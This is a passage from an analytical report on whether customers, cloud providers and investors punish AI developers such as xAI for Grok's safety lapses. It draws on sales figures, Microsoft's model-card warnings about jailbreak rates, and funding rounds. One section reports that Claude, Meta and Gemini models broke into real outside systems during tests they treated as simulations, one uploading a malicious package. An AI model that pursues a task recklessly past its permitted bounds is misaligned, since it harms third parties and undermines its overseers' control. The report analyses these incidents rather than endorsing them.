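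Business customers' behaviour suggests that they seldom punish safety lapses. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, based on a survey of about 150 technical leaders, found that only 11% had switched supplier in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had not changed models at all. Menlo concluded that those who switched mostly wanted better performance. If so few customers switch for any reason, a safety scandal would have to be very bad to cause a visible exodus.

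In its main 2025 survey, which covered 495 American decision-makers, Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, and all other developers, including xAI, the remaining 12%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but a separate survey also shows Anthropic gaining quickly. Among US consumers and workers who use AI, 48% said in 2026 that their company was using Claude, up from 21% a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2026) reposted.

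In explaining Anthropic's lead, Menlo emphasised how good the company's models were at writing code, which had become the largest business use of AI. The lead is consistent with buyers valuing Anthropic's reputation for safety, but they would have had reason to choose its models even if they did not.

Few people use Grok at work. Netskope, a security firm that monitors how its thousands of corporate customers connect to AI models, reported in 2025 that Grok had "failed to gain significant traction" in companies. By the spring of 2026, only 2 in every 1,000 corporate users were using it, down from a peak of 5, according to figures Netskope gave Satter and Alper for a Reuters report that May. Netskope tracks employees' traffic, so it may miss companies whose software calls Grok through a cloud provider. It may also count employees who use Grok without permission.

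Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, asked people who sign cloud contracts about Grok and found no interest. He described their response as somewhere between "no" and "why would you ask me that?" in The Register's *AWS reportedly to tuck Grok into Bedrock, despite zero enterprise demand* (29 May 2026). Quinn calls his canvass unscientific, and the people who talk to him are not a random sample, so it is best treated as an anecdote. Amazon presumably expected some customers to want Grok, because AWS announced that it was available 17 days after the article, in *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

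### Finding Grok's business sales

SpaceX does not publish a separate figure for Grok's sales to businesses. It combines xAI and X in a single AI segment, which had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Most of that revenue comes from other sources, so the total is nearly useless for judging whether companies want Grok. The prospectus and later quarterly results give enough detail to break the segment down.

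| Source of revenue | Who pays | What SpaceX disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising on X | Advertisers | Up $116 million in 2025 |
| Subscriptions to X and Grok | Mostly individuals | Up $365 million in 2025 |
| Data licensing | Companies that want X's data | Up $88 million in 2025 |
| Access to Grok through the API | Businesses and software developers | No separate figure |
| Computing rental | Companies that need computing power, including Anthropic | $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |

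Subtraction gives a rough estimate of the missing figure for API sales. SpaceX reported that non-advertising revenue grew by $465 million in 2025. Subscriptions and data licensing account for $453 million of that, leaving $12 million for API access and anything else. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2026 leaves $2 million of growth over a year earlier. SpaceX also stated that substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data, so API sales must have started from very little. They were probably no more than a few tens of millions of dollars in 2025, or around 1% of the segment's revenue.

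This estimate could be too low, because some companies buy Grok subscriptions for their staff and SpaceX may count that money with individual subscriptions. Social Media Today reported about 1.9 million paid subscribers to the SuperGrok plans and another 4.4 million to X's premium plans. SpaceX did not disclose how many of these subscriptions were for work.

Still, the estimate fits what is known about xAI's customers. Morgan Stanley and Palantir, a data-analysis company, were among its best-known customers. But two people who had worked for xAI told The Information that the two companies were mostly running small tests worth between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions each (*Why xAI Has an Uphill Battle Selling Grok to Businesses*). Morgan Stanley had arranged a large debt sale for xAI, so it had more reason than most banks to try Grok.

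Business sales were too small for a boycott to be visible in the segment's revenue, which rose from about $740 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $813 million in the third, the quarter of the Hitler posts. If every API customer had left that July, the third-quarter total would have been perhaps 1% lower.

The figures for 2026 are larger but no more informative. In the second quarter, computing rental brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the third quarter, the segment's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, including revenue from computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month after an initial ramp-up, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted in the Hacker News thread *SpaceX S-1*. At that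 rate, Anthropic alone would have supplied about half of the segment's revenue. Anthropic rents xAI's computers to run Claude, so its payments are not evidence that business customers are satisfied with Grok.

SpaceX attributed the third-quarter growth mainly to new computing deals, its purchase of Cursor and greater adoption of Grok, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion, has its own customers. Grok's sales may well have been rising by the autumn of 2026, but SpaceX did not disclose by how much, or whether the growth came from businesses or individuals.

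Advertisers are business customers too, and they have left Musk before. X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which SpaceX attributed to losing advertising partners. Advertisers have more to fear from hateful posts than a company that uses Grok to summarise contracts, because their brands can appear beside those posts. Even so, advertising revenue grew over 2025 as a whole, before falling by $100 million year on year in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX blamed a rebuild of its advertising system. That was also the quarter of the undressing images, so some advertisers may have stopped spending because of them.

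Weak business sales matter to SpaceX because it has promised investors much more. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors its products could address markets worth $28.5 trillion, with AI making up 93% of the total and business applications the vast majority of the AI share. A lasting reluctance among companies to use Grok would therefore hurt SpaceX, whatever the cause.

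### A bad reputation or a weak product?

Grok could have sold just as poorly without any scandal. xAI opened its API only in October 2024, when its main rivals already had established business customers. Its sales team for large companies had grown to just over a dozen people in about six months, and The Information reported that the team's inexperience was deterring many potential customers.

Grok also seems to have been a weaker product. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* was subtitled "Grok Is Falling Behind". Market strategist Cory Johnson said SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed in a fiercely competitive market, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

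People who dislike Musk or remember the Hitler posts may also judge Grok's work more harshly. Quinn's article is better evidence on this point than his canvass. He tested the leading models on some of his own side projects, comparing results without knowing which model had produced them, and still concluded that Grok wasn't good. The sample was small, but Grok's reputation could not have influenced his verdict.

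Mistral and Cohere, which also sell models to businesses, offer a rough comparison. Neither had a scandal like Grok's, yet in Menlo's 2025 survey they too were competing for the 12% left over by the three leaders. A small developer's low share is therefore not, by itself, evidence that customers punished it for a scandal.

Netskope saw Grok's share of corporate users drop by 60% from its peak. Grok's late start explains its low use but not this drop, since a newcomer with a decent product should gain users. Companies may have begun to avoid Grok because of its record, or employees may have tried it and gone back to something better.

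Consumer figures might help to separate these explanations, since individuals do not have to satisfy a legal department. Downloads of Grok fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to the Journal report that Low reposted. Corporate use fell by about the same proportion, which points towards a cause that affected everyone, such as better rivals. If only companies had been punishing Grok, its use at home should have held up. The comparison is crude, though, because January's downloads may have been unusually high while people wanted the image tools that were causing the scandal, and xAI then restricted those tools.

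Revenue suggests the opposite. In the first quarter of 2026, subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while revenue from API access and everything else outside advertising and data licensing grew by about $2 million. This growth evidently came mostly from individuals. But many of them were buying X's premium features, such as the blue tick, with Grok as an extra, and the API doesn't provide those features.

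On balance, Grok's quality and xAI's late start can explain most of its poor sales. Its reputation probably kept it off some shortlists, particularly for customer-facing chatbots. None of these figures separates customer-facing chatbots from internal uses, so they cannot be used to test the prediction that a scandal would hurt sales of customer-facing chatbots most.

### When models broke into real systems

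Anthropic is a useful comparison because it sells mainly to businesses, has a popular product and had a serious lapse. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

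Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google confirmed one in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

The break-ins harmed outsiders, so the counterparty rule predicts that customers would mostly ignore them. But they were also evidence about whether Claude respects boundaries, which matters to a company that lets it work inside its own network with passwords and access to files. Of the lapses that hurt somebody else, this kind should be the most likely to be punished by business customers.

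Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of a mass departure of customers. It reached $17 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed to about 47% from about 144%. Some slowing was inevitable, since another quarter of 144% growth would have required revenue of $28 billion. But growth also slowed in dollars, to $5.4 billion from nearly $7 billion the quarter before.

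Anthropic's explanations for the slowdown do not involve the break-ins. It told investors that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without these reductions and discounts, growth would have been about 52%, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been responsible. Worried customers may have demanded some of the discounts in return for staying, but Anthropic did not report why it gave them.

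Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing power it commits to for years. Losing customers would probably have reduced its need for extra computers, so the expense suggests that Anthropic had more work than its own capacity could handle, although it may have wanted some of the computers for training new models.

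It is unclear from this whether Anthropic lost business because of the break-ins. It disclosed the first one a month into the quarter and the last only three weeks before the quarter ended. A customer with an annual contract might have been angry in September but still had to pay until the following summer. In June the US government had also made Anthropic withdraw its flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from customers around the world, as The Stack reported in *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, "hollowed out" firms*. The withdrawal could have reduced sales at the end of the second quarter and made the third look better by comparison, or it could have driven customers away permanently. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic may also have deterred some buyers.

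Anthropic was also growing fast enough to hide a substantial penalty. Suppose the incidents cost Anthropic 5% of the revenue it would otherwise have earned that quarter, or about $900 million. Without them, its revenue would have grown 54% instead of 47%. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could have predicted its growth accurately enough to notice the difference.

Worried customers also had limited choice. Anthropic's and Google's models had both broken into other companies' systems, so switching from Claude to Gemini would not have avoided the problem. When the leading developers share a fault, customers can more easily tighten their own controls, as Nadella recommended a month later, than find a safer developer. They would keep paying Anthropic while they did so, and their worry would not affect its revenue.

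## Cloud providers that sell Grok

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent computing power to large companies, and all four now let customers pick Grok from a list of models and pay for it on their existing bill. If the four had refused to sell Grok, xAI would have had to sign up large companies one at a time, with a sales team of about a dozen people.

### Why a provider could be a strong check

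Large companies often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount. Their security staff have already approved the provider, which stores much of their data. A team that wants a model usually looks in that provider's catalogue first and may not look elsewhere.

A provider can also afford better tests than most of its customers. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, is expensive for one bank, but a provider can spread the cost over thousands of customers. The provider also writes the terms of use, so it can forbid certain uses or require customers to run a filter.

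Microsoft has a particular reason to be careful because it sells Grok in its own name. Grok is one of its "Direct from Azure" models, which customers buy under a single Microsoft licence. Microsoft runs these models and handles support, so a customer whose new Grok chatbot praised Hitler would complain to Microsoft. When it added Grok 3, Microsoft promised customers the service guarantees they would expect from any of its products (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's Grok 3 comes to Microsoft Azure*).

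Microsoft would have lost almost nothing in direct sales by refusing to sell Grok. Its cloud business, Azure, brought in more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. xAI's API sales through every channel were probably no more than a few tens of millions of dollars that year. For comparison, $30 million would be 0.04% of Azure's revenue.

### Why a provider might sell it anyway

Grok may be worth more to a cloud provider than its sales suggest, because a customer that can't find a model in one provider's catalogue might open an account with a competitor and then move its databases there too. Microsoft therefore wants to offer a wide range of models. When it listed Grok 3, it cited its commitment to an "open, diverse AI ecosystem" (Sambasivam, 2025, *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*). Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*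 compares this aim to an "AI supermarket" that stocks every vendor's models.

Providers also earn money from selling computing time, whichever model the customer runs. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with any developer that might buy or rent the chips.

However, Microsoft and Amazon could also gain from keeping Grok out of their catalogues or giving it a poor review, because they have invested in its rivals. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has multibillion-dollar investment and infrastructure deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Aws*. If Microsoft had banned Grok, Musk could have argued, with some plausibility, that it was protecting OpenAI. He had already made Microsoft a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

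Google's position is the most complicated. Its own model, Gemini, competes with Grok, and it has invested in Anthropic. But Lange (2026) reports in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that Google also bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015 and now rents computing power from the company. Any of these interests could explain a decision by Google to sell Grok or refuse to.

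### Microsoft's delay

Microsoft listed Grok 3 and a smaller version on 19 May 2025, days after Grok's "white genocide" replies. The timing immediately drew comment, including in ICAI's *Microsoft Teams Up with xAI to Host Grok Amid Controversy*. Nadella had pushed to have Grok ready for the first day of Microsoft's annual developer conference, and Musk appeared in Nadella's keynote. Customers could use the models free until early June and choose whether to filter Grok's answers. Sambasivam suggested "maximum openness for research" as one setting.

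The May lapse had no visible effect on Microsoft. But Microsoft would have had only a few days to cancel a launch it had already prepared, and xAI had just blamed a rogue employee and promised better controls.

The Hitler posts of 8 July had more effect. They alarmed people at Microsoft just as it was preparing to launch Grok 4, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Tom Warren, 2025), a Verge report based on unnamed sources. Microsoft's red team attacked the model throughout July, and one source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a *private preview*, a trial for a few invited customers. By then, news outlets were reporting that Grok had generated nude images of Taylor Swift.

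This was unusual for Microsoft, which offers most new OpenAI models on their release day. Earlier in 2025, Nadella had also rushed to add the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to the catalogue, and that speed became the company's new standard.

On 29 September, 82 days after xAI launched Grok 4, Microsoft made the model generally available to its customers. Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month "to enhance responsible design", but did not specify what xAI had changed. It also turned on its content filter by default and warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

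Warren's sources described a launch that was nearly ready when the posts appeared, which suggests that the scandal caused most of the 82-day delay. Grok 3 had also reached Azure late, however. xAI released it in February 2025 and opened it to outside software in April, and Microsoft began selling it about six weeks after that. If Grok 4 would have needed a similar time anyway, the posts and the bad test results added only another six weeks.

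Microsoft's delay reflected both concern for its reputation and ordinary product screening. Microsoft would presumably have tested Grok 4 even without a scandal, and bad results might have delayed it anyway. But the company had moved fast with Grok 3 and became more careful with Grok 4 only after the posts. The scandal probably prompted harder tests, and the results then justified the wait. If so, a buyer's concern about a lapse led to a real inspection of the product, which a developer cannot pass by keeping quiet for a few months.

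### Preview or full release?

Reports at the time treated September as the full release. Tom's Hardware wrote that the model was "available to everyone", which was true but incomplete. On 27 February 2026 Microsoft announced that Grok 4 was "now generally available", according to Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*. (By then Microsoft had renamed the catalogue Microsoft Foundry.)

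A public preview is a product that any customer can try, usually without service guarantees. General availability means that the provider supports the product for live use. The September release was therefore in effect a public preview, and general availability came 233 days after xAI launched Grok 4. A bank with a rule against using previews could not have offered Grok 4 to its customers until the end of February. Forty days later, Microsoft was already offering the next large Grok model.

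The 233 days should not all be counted as punishment, though, because Microsoft routinely starts new models in preview, including its later Grok models. Microsoft also does not seem to have reacted to every scandal. The full release came about six weeks after X barred Grok from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing, while regulators were still investigating. Microsoft's version of Grok 4 produces only text, so Microsoft could reasonably regard the undressing images as a fault in another product.

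### What the model cards tell a buyer

Microsoft publishes a model card for each Grok model in its catalogue. In *Grok 4* (2025), it rated the model "less aligned than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct". Microsoft said that, as a result, Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on tests of safety and of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. It also warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

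Companies rarely label a product they sell as worse than their other offerings. Microsoft did this for several versions of Grok, although the wording and the safeguards changed.

| Model on Azure | Microsoft's published rating | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, May 2025 | None in the launch announcement | Optional content filter |
| Grok 4, September 2025 | "Less aligned" than other models Microsoft sells directly | Filter on by default; customers advised to add safety instructions |
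| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | "Less safe" | Filter and safety instructions required; a further safety prompt that customers cannot switch off |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | "Less aligned", in a passage that names Grok 4.1 | The passage describes the fixed prompt on Grok 4.1 and advises using a filter |
| Grok 4.3, spring 2026 | "Less safe" | Filter and safety instructions required |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | None | General limits on use, with no filter requirement in the card |

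In its model cards for Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3, Microsoft specified that by harmful content it meant hateful, sexual and violent material and the glorification of self-harm. It also reported "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models. Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* and Microsoft's *grok-4.3* use nearly identical language, so by this measure Grok had not caught up with the other models between the two versions.

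Microsoft's card for Grok 4.20, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), is less helpful because its safety finding refers to Grok 4.1 throughout. A buyer cannot tell from the card whether Microsoft copied the passage from the older card and forgot to change the name, or had no results for the new model.

Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and these ratings favour models it profits from over a competitor's, so they should be treated with some caution. But Microsoft also loses money whenever a warning puts off a Grok customer. The National Security Agency, which has no such stake, reportedly reached a similar conclusion in its review of Grok. The ratings are probably right about the direction of the difference, though perhaps not its size.

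### How the safeguards work

The content filter is a separate program, Azure AI Content Safety, that checks text for categories such as hate, violence and sexual material. If it recognises Grok's output as hateful, it can block the text before a bank's customer sees it. A filter like this would probably have caught Grok's praise of Hitler, but it might well have missed "every damn time", which readers recognise as antisemitic only if they know the meme.

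The safety prompt is a set of standing instructions that Microsoft adds to the model and that the customer cannot remove. It protects a bank from its own careless system prompt and guards against a repeat of July 2025, when xAI's instructions on X made Grok's behaviour worse. But the prompt works only as long as the model follows it, and a jailbreak makes a model ignore its instructions. The safety prompt is therefore a weak remedy for the vulnerability to jailbreaks that Microsoft's tests kept finding.

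In the card for Grok 4.3, Microsoft required customers to use the filter and safety messages but conceded that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It told customers to run their own tests before using the model in a live product. A bank that read the card would learn that Microsoft had tested the model, disliked the results, added safeguards, and still thought some risk would probably remain.

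A bank would learn much less about safety from Microsoft's marketing than from its model cards. The card for Grok 4.1 Fast reported significantly worse results in safety testing, but Microsoft's announcement said only that the model "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing". Its next announcement, *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), left out the finding and repeated xAI's claims of high reliability. Microsoft called Grok 4.3 "production-ready", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows*, while the card labelled it a preview. Microsoft also recommends Grok 4.1 Fast for "customer support backends" on the same card that rates it less safe than other models.

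Grok 4.6 arrived on Microsoft Foundry on 26 August 2026, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). The ratings stopped with this release, and neither Microsoft's model card, *grok-4.6*, nor its launch announcement compares the model's safety with that of other models. The card tells users not to bypass "built-in safety mechanisms" but doesn't describe them.

Grok 4.6 may have done well enough in Microsoft's tests to need no warning. If so, it is odd that Microsoft didn't say so, since a model that had caught up would be easier to sell. Microsoft may not have finished its tests, because Grok 4.6 was in preview, but Grok 4.3 carried a warning in preview too. Or Microsoft may have stopped publishing such findings. A company choosing Grok in the autumn of 2026 had less information from Microsoft than one choosing it a year earlier.

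Microsoft's caution also varied within the company. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) began offering Grok 4.6 in its coding assistant, Copilot, including the business and enterprise versions, on 14 August, 12 days before Foundry did. GitHub reported that Grok had performed strongly in its internal coding tests. A lighter approach is defensible for Copilot because hateful output would harm a programmer less than a bank with a public chatbot.

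### Oracle, Google and Amazon

Oracle was already selling Grok 4 when Microsoft opened it to customers, as Tom's Hardware noted, so Microsoft's delay hurt xAI less than it would have if no other cloud had sold the model. Oracle had begun offering Grok in June 2025, between the May and July lapses, according to a timeline by Digital Applied (2026). The timeline is not very reliable, since it omits Microsoft's May listing and names Oracle as the first outside cloud to sell Grok, but the June date fits the other evidence.

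Oracle kept selling Grok during the largest scandal. It made Grok 4.1 Fast generally available on 21 January 2026, about a week after X restricted the undressing images, according to Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.1 Fast in OCI Generative AI* (2026). Google and Amazon began selling Grok later that year.

| Date in 2026 | Provider | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Oracle | Grok 4.1 Fast, generally available |
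| 24 March | Oracle | Grok 4.20 |
| 14 April | Google Cloud | Grok 4.20, now generally available |
| 15 June | Amazon Bedrock | Grok 4.3, Amazon's first Grok model |
| 19 August | Amazon Bedrock | Grok 4.6 |
| 21 August | Google Cloud | Grok 4.6, now generally available |
| 28 August | Amazon's government cloud | Grok 4.6 |

The dates come from the providers' own notices. Oracle (2026) announced the March release, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* and *Grok 4.6* give the two Google dates. Amazon announced its August listing in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Nine days later, it extended the listing to GovCloud, its separate set of data centres for US agencies and their contractors (AWS, 2026).

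AWS, Oracle and Google Cloud don't seem to have matched Microsoft's warnings. AWS said nothing about the model's safety when it announced Grok 4.3, which Microsoft had rated less safe than the other models it sold directly. AWS called it "especially well suited" to customer support, among other uses. Oracle recommended Grok 4.1 Fast for customer support too, and stressed that it made fewer factual errors than its predecessor. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists five Grok models, including Grok 4.7 from September 2026, and gives no safety rating for any of them.

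A chatbot's outburst would embarrass a company most in customer support, yet the companies that sell Grok recommend it for that use. Studies of older scandals suggest that business buyers would avoid Grok for customer support despite this advice.

By default, Google lets a customer send Grok 4.6 only 13 requests a minute, compared with 100 for Grok 4.20. Limits on a new model more often reflect a shortage of computing capacity than a conditional listing. Google cites overall performance and acceptable use as reasons for varying the limits between accounts.

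The three companies may still have tested Grok thoroughly, since a provider can red-team a model, dislike the results and demand changes without announcing any of it. But because they issued no public warnings, customers couldn't benefit from anything such tests found.

In the months after the undressing images of January 2026, when any penalty should have been heaviest, Amazon sold Grok for the first time, Google was selling it by April, and Oracle and Microsoft added new versions. This timing counts against the claim that organisations punish lapses. The companies' best defence is that the models they sell take in text and pictures but produce only text. But that also implies that a scandal in one part of a developer's business may hardly affect sales of another part.

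Amazon's absence from this group until June 2026 doesn't need to be explained as punishment for a safety lapse. Tom's Hardware noticed in autumn 2025 that Grok was missing from Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue, but the catalogue had other gaps. Amazon expanded its range of OpenAI models only in 2026, according to *Amazon Plans to Add SpaceX's Grok Models, Boosting AI Offering* (2026), a Business Insider report, and nobody would attribute that delay to a safety lapse.

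### Did Amazon want to sell chips?

Amazon's decision is puzzling because business buyers had shown little interest in Grok. One conjecture is that Amazon hoped to win SpaceX as a customer for its Trainium AI chip.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models on Bedrock and have both committed to renting large amounts of Trainium capacity. Four days after Grok appeared on Bedrock, Amazon was reportedly in talks to sell its chips to other companies (Curry, 2026, *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips*). SpaceX would be an obvious company to approach because it runs enormous data centres.

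But no agreement between Amazon and SpaceX is known, so the conjecture depends on what Amazon's other partners did. Amazon had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI, which explains their commitment to its chips at least as well as a place in its catalogue does. SpaceX had enough computing power to rent some of it to competitors, so it did not urgently need more. Amazon would have had reason to talk to many potential chip buyers in June 2026, so the four-day gap may be a coincidence.

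The simpler explanation is that Amazon wanted a full catalogue. Business Insider described the talks as part of a plan to make Bedrock the central hub for leading models, and by May 2026 Amazon was the only one of the four without Grok. SpaceX also had a reason to want the deal before its share sale, because it could then tell investors that Grok was available to Amazon's many corporate customers. If a chip deal did follow, the conjecture would be worth reconsidering. Neither explanation involves Grok's safety record.

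### Does conditional listing punish the developer?

Microsoft's treatment of Grok can be read as a penalty. Microsoft kept Grok 4 from most Azure customers for nearly three months, told them it was worse than other models on Azure, and made later versions harder to misuse. It may also have made Grok more expensive. For Grok 3, Microsoft charged $3 per million *tokens* (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $15 per million that the model generated. For Grok 4 with the filter included, it charged $5.50 and $27.50. A customer that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million would have paid $11,000 instead of $6,000. Microsoft didn't disclose how much of the increase paid for the filter, and some of it may just reflect the newer model.

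The direct cost to xAI was probably small. If Azure would have sold $5 million of Grok 4 a year, a generous guess given xAI's total API sales, an 82-day delay would have cost about $1.1 million before Microsoft took its share. The Pentagon contract xAI won that July could be worth far more. The harm to xAI's reputation with large companies could have been greater than the lost sales, because a newcomer needs a provider's endorsement more than an established developer does, but nobody outside the companies can measure that harm.

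A less flattering reading is that the conditions let Microsoft sell a model it would otherwise have struggled to justify selling. The warnings protect Microsoft as well as its customers. If Grok gives a bank's customers abusive answers, Microsoft can point out that it told the bank to use the filter, advised it to run its own tests and admitted that some risk would remain. The bank then bears more of the blame, while Microsoft and xAI keep their revenue. In February 2026 Microsoft reported, without giving figures, that customers' interest in Grok and their use of it had "continued to build". If that is true, the warnings had not driven customers away.

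The July delay fits the first reading well, and most of what came later fits the second. The wait grew shorter with each release. Microsoft trailed Oracle by 37 days with Grok 4.1 Fast and 15 days with Grok 4.20, and Amazon by only a week with Grok 4.6. Microsoft also dropped its higher price, charging $2 and $6 per million tokens for Grok 4.6, the same as xAI's prices in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Finally, the published rating disappeared.

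The wait for new Grok models on Microsoft's cloud had already shortened before Grok 4.6, while Microsoft was still rating Grok less safe than the models it was compared with and reporting significantly more successful jailbreaks. A penalty should ease when the developer fixes the fault, and Grok 4.6 may be safer, but time and competition explain the shorter wait better than improvement does. As more clouds sold Grok, a slow launch or a frank warning was more likely to send a customer elsewhere. For example, a bank put off by Microsoft's card for Grok 4.3 could find the same model on Amazon from June 2026, recommended for customer support. Microsoft would lose the sale, but xAI would not, and the bank's customers would be no safer.

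## Investors

xAI would have struggled to survive if investors had stopped funding it in 2025, because it was spending far more on chips and data centres than it earned. Losing a bank as a Grok customer would cost it only a small sale. Investors are therefore potentially the most powerful of the four groups, but they are also the furthest from the product. When Grok abuses a stranger, shareholders lose no money until a customer leaves, a regulator closes a market to xAI or a court awards damages.

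### How investors could punish a lapse

An investor can refuse to fund a developer, but this hurts the developer only if most other investors refuse too. Otherwise, the developer can raise the money from others.

An investor can also insist on a lower price. When a private company raises money, it and the investor agree on its value, which determines the investor's share. A company that raises $20 billion at a valuation of $230 billion, counting the new money, gives up 8.7% of its ownership. If a scandal cut the valuation by a fifth, the company would have to give up 10.9% to raise the same amount. The existing owners would lose another 2.2% of the company, worth about $4 billion at the lower valuation.

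Investors can attach conditions to their money, such as a board seat or an outside safety audit before the next instalment. Similarly, contracts for most large loans restrict what the borrower may do until it repays.

Once a company's shares trade publicly, an unhappy investor can sell them. The company already has the money it raised, so a falling share price hurts it indirectly. Its next share sale brings in less, and staff paid partly in shares may leave.

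Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, usually one asking the company for a report. Most such votes in the US are advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal that passes. Shareholders can also sue, but they generally have to show that the company misled them, so harm to the women whose clothes Grok removed in photographs would not be enough.

A shareholder vote is almost useless for punishing SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its share sale, describes one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten. Musk has enough votes to decide shareholder proposals, so a proposal could fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

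### Why funding rounds are weak evidence

A listed company's share price moves all day, and any holder can push it down by selling. A private company may set a price only once or twice a year, and it is set by the investors who want to buy. If a hundred funds had considered investing in xAI after the Hitler posts and ninety had declined in disgust, the announcement would have named only the ten that invested.

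A company's headline valuation can also be misleading. Investors in private companies usually buy *preferred shares*, which often entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. A nervous investor may accept a high valuation in return for stronger protection of this kind, so a scandal can worsen the company's terms without changing its reported valuation.

Investors and companies often agree on a price weeks before they announce it, so a funding round that closes during a scandal may reflect what investors thought before the scandal began.

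### xAI's fundraising

xAI seldom published its valuation, so most of the figures below come from press reports.

| Date | Financing | Valuation of xAI | Nearest lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 July 2025 | $5 billion in shares and $5 billion in debt | Not disclosed | A week before the Hitler posts |
| 12 July 2025 | Report that SpaceX would invest $2 billion | Not disclosed | Four days after the posts |
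| 19 September 2025 | Report of a $10 billion round | $200 billion, but Musk denied that xAI was raising money | About a month after the exposed chats |
| November 2025 | Report of talks to raise $15 billion | $230 billion | Before the undressing images |
| 6 January 2026 | $20 billion "Series E" round | $230 billion, as reported | During the undressing images |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI with its own shares | $250 billion | Regulators still investigating the images |
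| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists at $135 a share | No separate figure | Five months after the images |

The Wall Street Journal reported SpaceX's $2 billion investment within a day of xAI's apology for the Hitler posts. Musk ran both companies, so the investment does not show what an independent investor thought. The price reported in November suggests that CNBC's disputed September figure was roughly right, whatever the status of the round at the time.

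The January round looks like the best evidence that investors did not care. Reuters reports in *Musk's xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026) that xAI had aimed for $15 billion and raised $20 billion. xAI announced the round while Grok was posting thousands of sexualised images an hour. Schroeder wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion as Grok is investigated for deepfakes* that investors "seemingly didn't mind". S&P Global (2026) counted $45.5 billion in funding rounds that January, and xAI's round was equal to 44% of that total.

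But newspapers had been reporting the price since November, and the undressing images began to spread widely less than two weeks before the announcement. Most investors had probably committed by then. The scandal clearly didn't lower the price, but it had little time to do so.

It also matters who invested. xAI (2026) listed Valor Equity Partners and Baron Capital, both long-standing backers of Musk's companies, alongside Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority. Nvidia, which also invested, makes the chips on which xAI was going to spend much of the money, so it had reasons to invest that were unrelated to Grok's behaviour.

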